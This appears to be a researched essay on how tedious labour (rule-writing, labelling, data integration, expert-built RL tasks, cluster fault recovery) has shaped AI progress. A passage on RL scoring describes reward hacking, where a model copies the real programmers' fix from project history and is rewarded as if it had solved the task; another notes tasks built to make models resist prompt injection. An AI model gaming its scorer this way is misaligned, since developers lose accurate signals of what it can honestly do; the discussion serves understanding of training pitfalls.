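Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems. According to Gill, the actual market was about a tenth that size, and many vendors failed or had to reorganise.

Some of those companies failed because they sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used, and from about 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs well enough. Their customers were often doing better. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter of the period, reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over three years, partly because new products ran on the mainframes they already had.

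Upkeep matters more in explaining why individual systems were abandoned. Gill concluded that most of them had not missed their technical or economic goals. More often, users never accepted the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or management changed its priorities. He classes all four as managerial problems, but the second and third are about who would do the upkeep.

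DEC's experience with its expert system XCON suggests how easily maintenance could go wrong. In *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account from inside the company, Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who inherited XCON knew little about AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A smaller company that lost its one trained engineer could not have provided this kind of training, and if its rules changed as quickly as DEC's, its system would have been useless within a year or two.

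The rules were just as hard to write in 1982, when investment was rising, as in 1988, when it was falling, so the bottleneck is a poor explanation for the timing of the crash. It is also hard to separate from a lack of ideas. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a commentator's recollection of the industry, blames the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules. It also blames two problems that more patient interviewing would not have fixed: the systems' inability to use data and the assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads.

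The years after the crash were among the closest AI has come to a stall, although other branches of the field kept moving. Speech recognition improved during the 1990s with statistical methods, and a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. Over the following two decades, programs that found patterns in examples took over most of the work that expert systems were meant to do. Engineers no longer had to get rules from specialists, but they needed many examples labeled with the right answers.

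### Cyc

One group tried to overcome the bottleneck by sheer labour. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, because he thought expert systems failed for lack of common sense. He liked to point out that a medical program given details of a rusty car might diagnose measles. He had people write down, in formal logic, the everyday facts that textbooks leave out, such as that a person who has died stays dead.

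In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that within about a decade it would have enough knowledge to learn mainly from text, with people correcting its mistakes. By 2017 the knowledge base held about 24.5 million statements, the project had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and staff were still entering knowledge by hand. A statement may be simpler than what Lenat meant by a rule, but the project had taken at least three times the person-years he estimated.

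Cyc never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat intended, although Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, found paying customers for it. Large language models have since absorbed much everyday knowledge by learning to predict text. They also produce fluent but false statements, and Lenat argued shortly before his death in 2023 that they would be more trustworthy if combined with a system like Cyc, whose reasoning a person can check step by step.

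Cyc should have done far better if careful data entry was all that AI lacked in 1984. The project had money and staff for decades, and the staff did the work, but each hour of labour achieved too little. The field got further once it had a method for learning from text that people had written for each other.

### ImageNet

In the mid-2000s, most image recognition researchers competed to write better algorithms, and tested them on image collections with a few dozen or at most a few hundred kinds of object. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, thought the collections were the problem. She wanted to collect photographs of nearly everything named by a noun in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Colleagues advised her to work on something more useful for her career, and she struggled to get grants for the project.

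Li first thought of paying students $10 an hour to find the pictures, but worked out that they would need about 90 years. Her team instead used software to look up each noun on image search engines, in several languages, and download the results, many of which were wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, then read a definition of the noun and picked out the pictures that matched. Several workers judged each picture, and harder categories, such as "Burmese cat", needed more votes than easier ones, such as "cat".

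About 49,000 people in 167 countries helped label the pictures in ImageNet. The first version, in 2009, had 3.2 million images in more than 5,000 categories, and the collection later grew to 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each program had five guesses per test picture. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a couple of years, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4%.

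Networks of this general design had existed since the 1980s, so ImageNet is the clearest case in AI of a known method being held up until somebody did the dull work of labelling pictures. The length of the delay is harder to estimate. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, so it would largely have memorised the pictures in a much smaller collection. But it also needed several newer training techniques and five or six days on two graphics cards that nobody could have bought in 2000. If Li had finished ImageNet ten years earlier, researchers would still have had to wait for the chips, so the missing labels may have delayed the field by only a few years.

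The labels later became less important. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. It matched a standard ImageNet-trained network on ImageNet's test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

### Upkeep in applied machine learning

When companies put machine learning into their products, they also took on tedious work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) described this work at Google. Technical debt is the future work programmers create by taking shortcuts now. The paper suggests that at most 5% of the code in a mature system may do machine learning, while the rest moves data in and out.

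Changing a learned system also carries risks that changing ordinary software doesn't. Suppose a model uses a hundred kinds of information to predict which advertisements people will click. If an engineer removes one, retraining shifts the weight the model gives to all the others, and its errors turn up in new places. If another team has been using the model's predictions without telling anyone, their product changes too. Sculley and colleagues were reporting from experience and did not measure how much time any of this took.

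Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) have numbers, in a paper whose title begins *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and lending, in India, the United States and several African countries. They asked about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes further trouble later on. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in the same project. These were the main causes (many people had met more than one):

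| Cause of the cascade | Share of the 53 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data, for instance because a camera moved or got dirty | 54.7% |
| The developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% |
| The people collecting the data had little reason to do it well | 32.1% |
| Nobody had documented the data properly for other organisations | 20.8% |

The 92% is a share of people, many with years of experience, and doesn't mean 92% of projects failed. The researchers also chose fields where good data is scarce and mistakes are serious. Still, the third cause in the table fits the earlier point about status, because the nurses and field workers who collected the data often did it on top of their regular jobs and got no credit for it.

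Companies have responded with tools and specialist staff for what is called MLOps (machine learning operations). Engineers now track versions of data and models as they do with code, and run automatic checks on whether new data still resembles the training data. Alenezi (2026) reviews this literature in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* and thinks the direction of the change is well established, but that researchers have not measured its size well enough. Alenezi also finds that systems built on language models add new things to maintain, such as prompts and the document collections that a model searches. AI research moved very quickly between 2015 and 2021, so these problems did not stop the people developing AI, however much they hindered the companies using it.

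### Getting data out of companies

Sarah Constantin, who worked at the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, has described the work that comes before any of this. Palantir's business was largely data integration, which means getting a customer's records into one place and one format. A factory's records may be on paper or hard to extract from individual machines. Constantin heard of an aircraft manufacturer that kept all its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms.

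Constantin thinks the hardest part is getting permission. Departments distrust each other, managers fear that the results will make them look bad, and security rules from different offices can contradict one another. One company she worked with required would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything. Palantir won over executives and ordinary users, then relied on both to pressure the managers in between. At least a third of its employees worked on setting up customers this way.

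To clean the data, engineers had to ask people who knew the machines about things the readings didn't show. If two columns of sensor readings are identical, for example, one may be a copy that can safely be deleted, or two sensors may have agreed because of how the machine was set that day. Constantin found that the work of negotiating for data and cleaning it grew roughly in proportion to the amount sought. Ordinary software can be copied for another customer at little cost, but here each new customer needed nearly as many meetings as the first. She expects AI to spread through industry only as fast as people can hold those meetings.

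One reply to Constantin was that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to go through existing firms. It could learn from published papers and public datasets, build its own specialised tools and run its own experiments with robots. The person who argued this admitted that a small prototype built this way could transform the world in few areas, and most of his examples involved self-replicating technology. Constantin agreed that an AI able to run its own experiments was "potentially the whole game". She expected this fairly soon in narrow areas, such as biology that involves only moving liquids and photographing the results, but much later in general chemistry, where the methods vary too much.

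Another reader, who worked in software, thought that even the AI of 2024 would make data integration many times faster, and that most large companies would have their data in order within a few years. Constantin had tried chatbots on data cleaning that year and found it quicker to write the scripts herself. Neither argument settles how quickly access will improve, because however well software cleans data, someone must still grant it access. Whether companies will let AI developers train on their records is a separate question.

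### More labour or a better method

More labour ended the shortage of labelled pictures, kept XCON useful for years, and has been the usual answer to data integration. The labour put into Cyc did not achieve its aim, and for most purposes learning from examples replaced writing rules. Even so, skipping the dull work to wait for a better method could delay that method. Most researchers became convinced that large neural networks were worth pursuing because of ImageNet's labels, and those networks later made the labels much less necessary. Without the labelling, the better method would probably have come later.

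The newer methods also depend on human labour, but other people had already done it. They wrote encyclopaedia articles, argued on forums and captioned their holiday photographs for their own reasons, and AI developers could collect the results cheaply. This removed the old bottleneck much faster than hiring could have. Developers are less likely to find such ready-made data for work that leaves no public record, which includes most of what Constantin was trying to get from factories and some of what AI companies now pay experts to write down.

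## How much of current AI progress depends on data work?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies still began with text from the web, but they also spent heavily on unpublished data. They paid professionals to record how they work and bought practice tasks from specialist suppliers. It is hard to measure how much progress came from this, because the companies keep their data secret and forecasters usually count better data as better algorithms.

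### Filtering web text

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of the main public collections of web text from 2019 to 2025 shows how much the filtering has changed. In 2019 researchers used OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with duplicates removed. It held about nine billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. By 2025 researchers building collections such as UltraFineWeb started with scrapes of the whole web, trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model, and discarded the rest.

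A strict filter leaves less text, so the developer has to show the model the same pages dozens of times. This tends to work worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Most newer collections are also different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, so better filtering draws on text that people have already gathered.

### Paying professionals to show their work

The web has many finished spreadsheets but few records of how people built them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a gap in data coverage, meaning the skill is missing from the data altogether. More Wikipedia articles would increase the quantity of data, and better step-by-step solutions to maths problems would improve its quality, but neither would show a model how an analyst builds a forecast in Excel.

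OpenAI has reportedly tried to fill this gap with Project Mercury, paying former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to imitate. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, heard that one good demonstration of a task is enough for this kind of training. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task and a reliable way to score them. Demonstrations therefore suit work that an expert can do easily but that can't be scored automatically.

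Developers find many of these experts through go-betweens. The largest include Surge and Mercor, which started as a recruitment firm. By early 2026 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, and paid them up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting. In total it paid them more than $1.5 million a day. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes contracts that usually last at least three months. The contractors invent tasks, write the expected solutions, decide how to score them, and sometimes grade a model's answers themselves.

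### One environment, from task to score

Barber and Denain describe an environment for training a model to do spreadsheet work, a copy of Excel in which the model has to turn a table of raw data into a summary of revenue by region. Software engineers build the copy. Someone who knows finance then writes the instructions, prepares the raw data and works out the correct summary. A scoring program compares the model's table with that summary. It should accept correct totals even if the regions are in a different order, but reject them if the model took them from a hidden answer file.

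A second expert may then attempt the task without seeing the answer. If they fail, the instructions may be unclear or the task impossible. Developers also run a model on the task many times to see how hard it is. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by comparing its better attempts at a task with its worse ones, so it learns nothing if all of them get the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

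1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, and nearly all the computing time would be wasted. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may discard the task and move on to a harder one. Someone therefore has to keep supplying new tasks as models improve, much as DEC's staff had to keep rewriting XCON's rules.

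A faulty scorer can reinforce the wrong behavior. In a coding task, for example, the model may search the project's later history and copy the real programmers' fix, which is a form of reward hacking. If three of 64 attempts solve the problem honestly and one copies the fix, all four get the same score, and training reinforces the copying along with the real work. If the problem is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, training reinforces only the copying. So a flaw in the scorer may do the most damage on the difficult tasks that developers most want models to learn. A scorer that is too strict rejects correct solutions, which makes the model less likely to use the right method.

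The people Barber and Denain interviewed named reward hacking as a top concern, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a scorer robust, so much of the labour comes after the expert's first draft. Managers also have to check the contractors, some of whom may be using a chatbot to write their answers. For creating tasks, subject knowledge and experience with current models matter more than training in machine learning.

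### What the data costs

Barber and Denain collected estimates that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. The environment around the tasks often costs extra. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as the office messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Customers pay four or five times as much to be the only buyer.

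Spending less on an RL task can waste more money in compute than it saves, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected a typical attempt to use 500,000 tokens by mid-2026. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, each training run would use $480 of compute on one task, and five runs would use $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would make little sense if the cheaper task wasted most of that compute.

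The calculation uses the price customers pay for compute, which is probably more than the developer's cost. With the 100,000 tokens that were typical when Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, the total was $480. They also run Mechanize, which sells such tasks and would gain from higher prices. Elsewhere, Mechanize has said that developers want very large numbers of cheaper environments, and that they pay more per item for the tests human researchers use to judge a finished model.

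Total spending is harder to establish, and the most reliable figures come from company accounts. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, summarises a financial document on Mercor that The Information obtained. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses that filing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* give only rough estimates of other spending.

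| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on RL environments | over $1 billion in a year | A plan it had discussed, as The Information reported in September 2025 |
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models | Financial document, via 茄子 |
| Spending on outside data | billions of dollars a year | Rough estimate in Transformer |
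| Compute used to make data | about 20% of the total | Guesses that Transformer repeats |
| Anthropic's compute bill, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company filing, via Tom's Hardware |

A billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks at the usual prices, if none of it were spent on the environments around them. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks it extracted from public software projects. Even figures for past revenue can be unreliable. Kourabi and Patel say Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, while Bloomberg put the figure at about $870 million.

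Compute still costs much more than data. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, that was at most about a twelfth of what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Yet ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that human data costs more than training compute. Both can be true if ddkang's "training" means only the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on final training runs. A developer could easily spend more than $500 million on data but far less than $5 billion.

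Little evidence supports the guess that a fifth of compute goes into making data. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 10% of research compute at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest covers experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data (data that a model generates for training), and nobody has published separate figures for these. If the guess were right, Anthropic would have used about $1.8 billion of compute to make data in half a year, probably more than it paid its outside data suppliers.

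### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress". They measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same level of performance a year later. If the requirement falls by half, efficiency has doubled. This measure includes every gain that doesn't come from more compute, including gains from better data.

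Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks the label "algorithmic progress" has misled people. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model released in 2025, performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same design. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also had a lot of synthetic maths, code and question-answering data that closely resembled what people test models on. Millidge compares the models to two equally talented children taking an exam, one who has wandered in from the jungle and one whose parents have drilled it for the exam since birth. The second child will do much better.

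Millidge draws on experience in the field and concedes that his case is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes testing it by training older and newer designs on older and newer data, with the same amount of compute, to see which change helps more.

Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment that crossed public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The experimenters worked out how much compute the 2019 recipes or data would have needed to match later ones. At the largest compute budget they tried, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

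Changing the data and the recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is only a little more than the data achieved alone, and well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two factors would give. The experimenters call the gains mostly independent, and the gains in test scores were close to additive, but the compute savings evidently overlap.

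Results from small models may also overstate the value of good data, because small models have little capacity and junk does them more harm. A large model can still learn what is useful from a huge, messy collection. Many improvements in model design hardly show up at small scale because they are meant to keep enormous training runs from breaking down. The experiment left out synthetic data, expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so it did not test most of the data work that companies now pay for.

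Other researchers have looked for the source of the gains in the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested a series of improvements one at a time, and most did little. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, attributes most of the pre-training gains to changes whose benefit grows with compute. The most important was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, the Transformer would be more than ten thousand times as efficient at 10²³ operations.

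On this account, progress came largely from a couple of old ideas and much bigger computers, rather than the steady stream of clever ideas usually credited. This doesn't contradict Millidge very directly, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and data that teaches a model to pass exams or fix software may barely affect that score. They also had to extrapolate a long way, since none of their experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations.

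Historical records can't settle the question either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fits a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms. This kind of fit can't distinguish a better design from a better dataset. One of the paper's estimates is that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64.

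Ho has since reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and attributes much of the progress to data. His best guess, counting post-training, is a tenfold gain each year. That would compound to a factor of about a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the modest differences in their designs can't easily explain. He also notes that models improved over the latest year with little growth in training compute, so gains that depend on scale can't explain the improvement well. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

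Data probably accounts for a large part of the efficiency gains, and perhaps most of them. The small-scale experiment supports this for pre-training. For post-training, there is much more evidence of spending, since companies pay experts and buy environments, but the effect of that spending has been measured much less.

### Skills bought one at a time

If progress came mainly from better learning methods, each new skill should take less work to teach than the last. If it came from thousands of hand-made tasks in maths and programming, teaching a model accountancy might take thousands more. Millidge compares this reliance on hand-made tasks to the expert systems of the 1980s, except that professionals now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. He came to expect human-level AI somewhat later because the need for so much hand-made data suggests that current models lack a person's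 ability to learn.

It is uncertain how well skills learned on one kind of task carry over to others. Forethought says generalisation from reinforcement learning is still fairly limited. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and that demand for them may be shrinking. Developers have started buying tasks in office work, photography, music and design. They would have less reason to do this if training on code had taught models those skills. Still, Epoch AI sees some generalisation and does not think that narrow preparation for tests explains most of the progress.

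Even with no carry-over between occupations, a developer could keep making progress for a long time. Suppose it bought 10,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations, at $2,000 each. The total would be $20 billion, roughly what analysts projected OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2026. If all of it went to experts paid $100 an hour, it would cover a year of full-time work for 100,000 people, more than three times as many as Mercor had. The numbers are invented, and long or delicate tasks would cost more, but the industry could afford this much over several years. Progress would be slow and uneven as the developer worked through the occupations in turn.

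### The limit on human text

Pre-training faces a different limit, because developers can't commission another internet's worth of text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have been increasing the amount of text they use much faster than people write it.

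Forethought thinks that a shortage of good internet text is already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It says this shortage held progress back in 2025, but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. For example, according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

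Synthetic data has helped most in subjects where software can check an answer. A model can write thousands of maths problems and attempt them, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass a check. Larger models can also write training material for smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early language model trained to copy the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But this kind of copying mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, and somebody still has to train the larger model first.

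Synthetic data helps less where checking is slow. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where checking a model's idea may require a laboratory experiment. Mixtures that include some human writing also often work better than purely synthetic data. There would be no human examples to collect for skills beyond any expert's. The shortage projected for 2028 would therefore slow one route to better models, and it would hurt most in fields where developers can't replace text with tasks that software can score.

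### Scarce experts or a growing supply

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, thinks expertise is the main limit. Some of the company's tasks train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. He needs skilled red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to write these tasks. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." Filming experts at their ordinary jobs would be quicker, but he considers the result too unstructured for current training methods. He warns that anyone who rushes the work will "just produce slop."

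Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." Software companies already produce many coding tasks without writing each one by hand. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with about 450,000 pull requests, or changes that programmers proposed to shared software. The project kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote instructions for installing each piece of software. The system then ran the tests before and after the real fix to check that at least one failed at first and that all the failing ones passed afterwards.

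Fewer than one in twenty of the changes became usable tasks, for a total of 21,336. Researchers on the SWE-smith project increased the supply by adding bugs to working programs and keeping the bugs that made a test fail. Both methods depend on programmers' existing tests, so they are little help in law or medicine, where people still write most of the scoring guides.

Suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to 茄子. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Its chief executive, Foody, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim has some support because tasks that have become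 too easy need to be replaced.

If experts were scarce in general, they should be able to claim a growing share of what developers spend. At Mercor, their share seems to have fallen. The company paid contractors about two-thirds of its revenue in 2026, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence from a single company, and an average over tens of thousands of people would hide a shortage of a few hundred red-teamers.

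One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. McIntyre's warning about haste fits this account too, though he may be describing a narrower field. A supplier can recruit another thousand doctors in a few weeks, but it takes longer to find people who can tell which of the doctors' tasks are good. Another founder said this was the only thing keeping the company's revenue from growing faster, so developers were ready to buy more good tasks than suppliers could make.

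## How much do infrastructure failures slow AI development?

Once a developer has its data, its engineers still have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Memory and network cables fail, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model has a fault every few hours. In 2022 these faults could waste more than half of a training run. By 2025 well-run clusters were losing 3% to 5% of their time to them, although the problem came back when developers started linking 100,000 chips.

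### Why one chip can stop a training run

Engineers spread training over many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each GPU handles a share of the data or the model. At the end of every step, the GPUs combine their results to work out how to adjust the model. None can continue until all have sent their results, so if one fails, the rest stall. The usual communication software can't drop the failed GPU because it needs a full list of GPUs at the start, so engineers or their software have to stop the whole job, replace the faulty machine and start again.

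A training run doesn't have to start over after a failure, because the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything the run needs to continue. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a model whose developers published most of their working records, describes the routine on a fairly small cluster of 480 GPUs. Hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each failure, and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

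### How often to save

Saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a failure, and saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. Let C be the time it takes to save, M the average time between failures, and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M. Altogether,

share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M).

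The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2CM). Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule. At this T, the share lost is √(2C/M).

Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, gives a realistic value for M. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update software, and 419 were unplanned, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Later papers often give a shorter interval of 2.7 or 2.8 hours. They probably include the planned interruptions, since dividing the 54 days by all 466 gives 2.8 hours.

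Suppose that saving takes one minute:

| Cluster | Time to save | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's failure rate | 1 minute | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% |
| Ten times as many chips | 1 minute | 18.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| Ten times as many chips, faster saving | 6 seconds | 18.6 minutes | 2 minutes | 10% |

A developer that makes its cluster ten times larger has to save its training progress ten times faster to keep losing the same share of its time. This rule is only rough when losses are high, because it assumes that failures are rare compared with saves and never happen during one. It also ignores the time needed to restart.

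A job on ten times as many chips won't necessarily fail ten times as often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate per chip, Llama 3's larger run would have failed every half-hour instead of every three hours. Hardware quality and the care engineers take with it evidently matter a good deal.

### From OPT-175B to 100,000 chips

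Meta had a much harder time with OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 GPUs and released in 2022. Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 machines in all, and Meta published their logbook. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), reports that handling failures took up 56% of the total time. Hardware may not have caused all of this, because training itself sometimes became unstable, and engineers then had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller updates to the model.

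Llama 3's run spent over 90% of its time on useful training, with about 16 times as many chips. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later reached up to 97% useful time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs.

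Much of ByteDance's improvement came from several unglamorous changes. The software keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster that are unlikely to fail at the same moment, so it doesn't have to fetch them from distant storage. It can save after every step, which takes less than 0.9% of training time. Spare machines run self-tests before they are needed. When engineers want to change the training code, the software can hold the change until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. Deliberate restarts to adjust code or data made up 17.3% of all incidents in ByteDance's language-model training over three months.

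At around 100,000 chips, the usual way of recovering from failures stops working well. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful work. With 100,000 GPUs, there was a failure every 18 minutes and restarting took up to ten, which left eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

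| Run | GPUs | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 44% |
| Llama 3 | about 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, usual method | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, new method | about 100,000 | 80% |

At 44%, the larger cluster does as much work as 44,000 GPUs that never fail, while the 32,000-GPU job does as much as about 31,000. Meta would be using three times as many chips to get 1.4 times as much done. If failures kept rising in proportion to the number of chips and restarts still took ten minutes, a cluster of 180,000 would fail every ten minutes and get nothing done. On those assumptions, adding chips beyond about 90,000 would reduce the useful work done.

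Meta's engineers divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others carry on. The restarted group copies the current state of the model directly from healthy GPUs and rejoins. This cut the time lost per failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model, but they had to extrapolate from experiments with 256 GPUs.

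Other researchers had already proposed the basic idea, and much of the paper is about making it work at this size. The need for laborious engineering to put a known method into use is consistent with the argument about schlep. But until that work was done, Meta lost only some efficiency on its largest clusters, and its engineers could always fall back on 32,000 chips.

### Faults that give no warning

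A GPU that fails outright is fairly easy to deal with. ByteDance's software usually detects the failure within about a minute and finds the faulty machine in two to 15 minutes. Faults without a clear error message take much longer to diagnose. When one job hung, the engineers needed more than an hour and a half to find out why. In another case, a GPU occasionally produced incorrect results, and they needed over eight hours of tests to identify the machines responsible. Meta had 37 interruptions of this kind in its 32,000-GPU job, all from seven machines, and some of the investigations lasted several days.

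While engineers look for such a fault, thousands of good GPUs may be idle. Wan and colleagues' software restarts the job without finding the exact cause. It compares what the different processes were doing when the job hung, then removes the whole group of machines that looks suspicious. This removes some healthy machines too, but it wastes less GPU time than keeping the rest waiting.

OpenAI's engineers met a software version of the same problem while training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025. The model needed more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so they trained it across several, which brought new kinds of failure. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the engineers' recorded talk about the run, they had to choose between delaying the launch and fixing problems during the run. Training was so slow at first that their status tracker showed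 about two years remaining, but it sped up a lot after they fixed a few of the problems.

One bug was in a summing function that the training code used only in unusual cases. It caused a crash once in hundreds or thousands of steps, so the engineers could have ignored it. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for machine learning, says that rare bugs like this one also led to wrong results with no error message and took extensive work to find.

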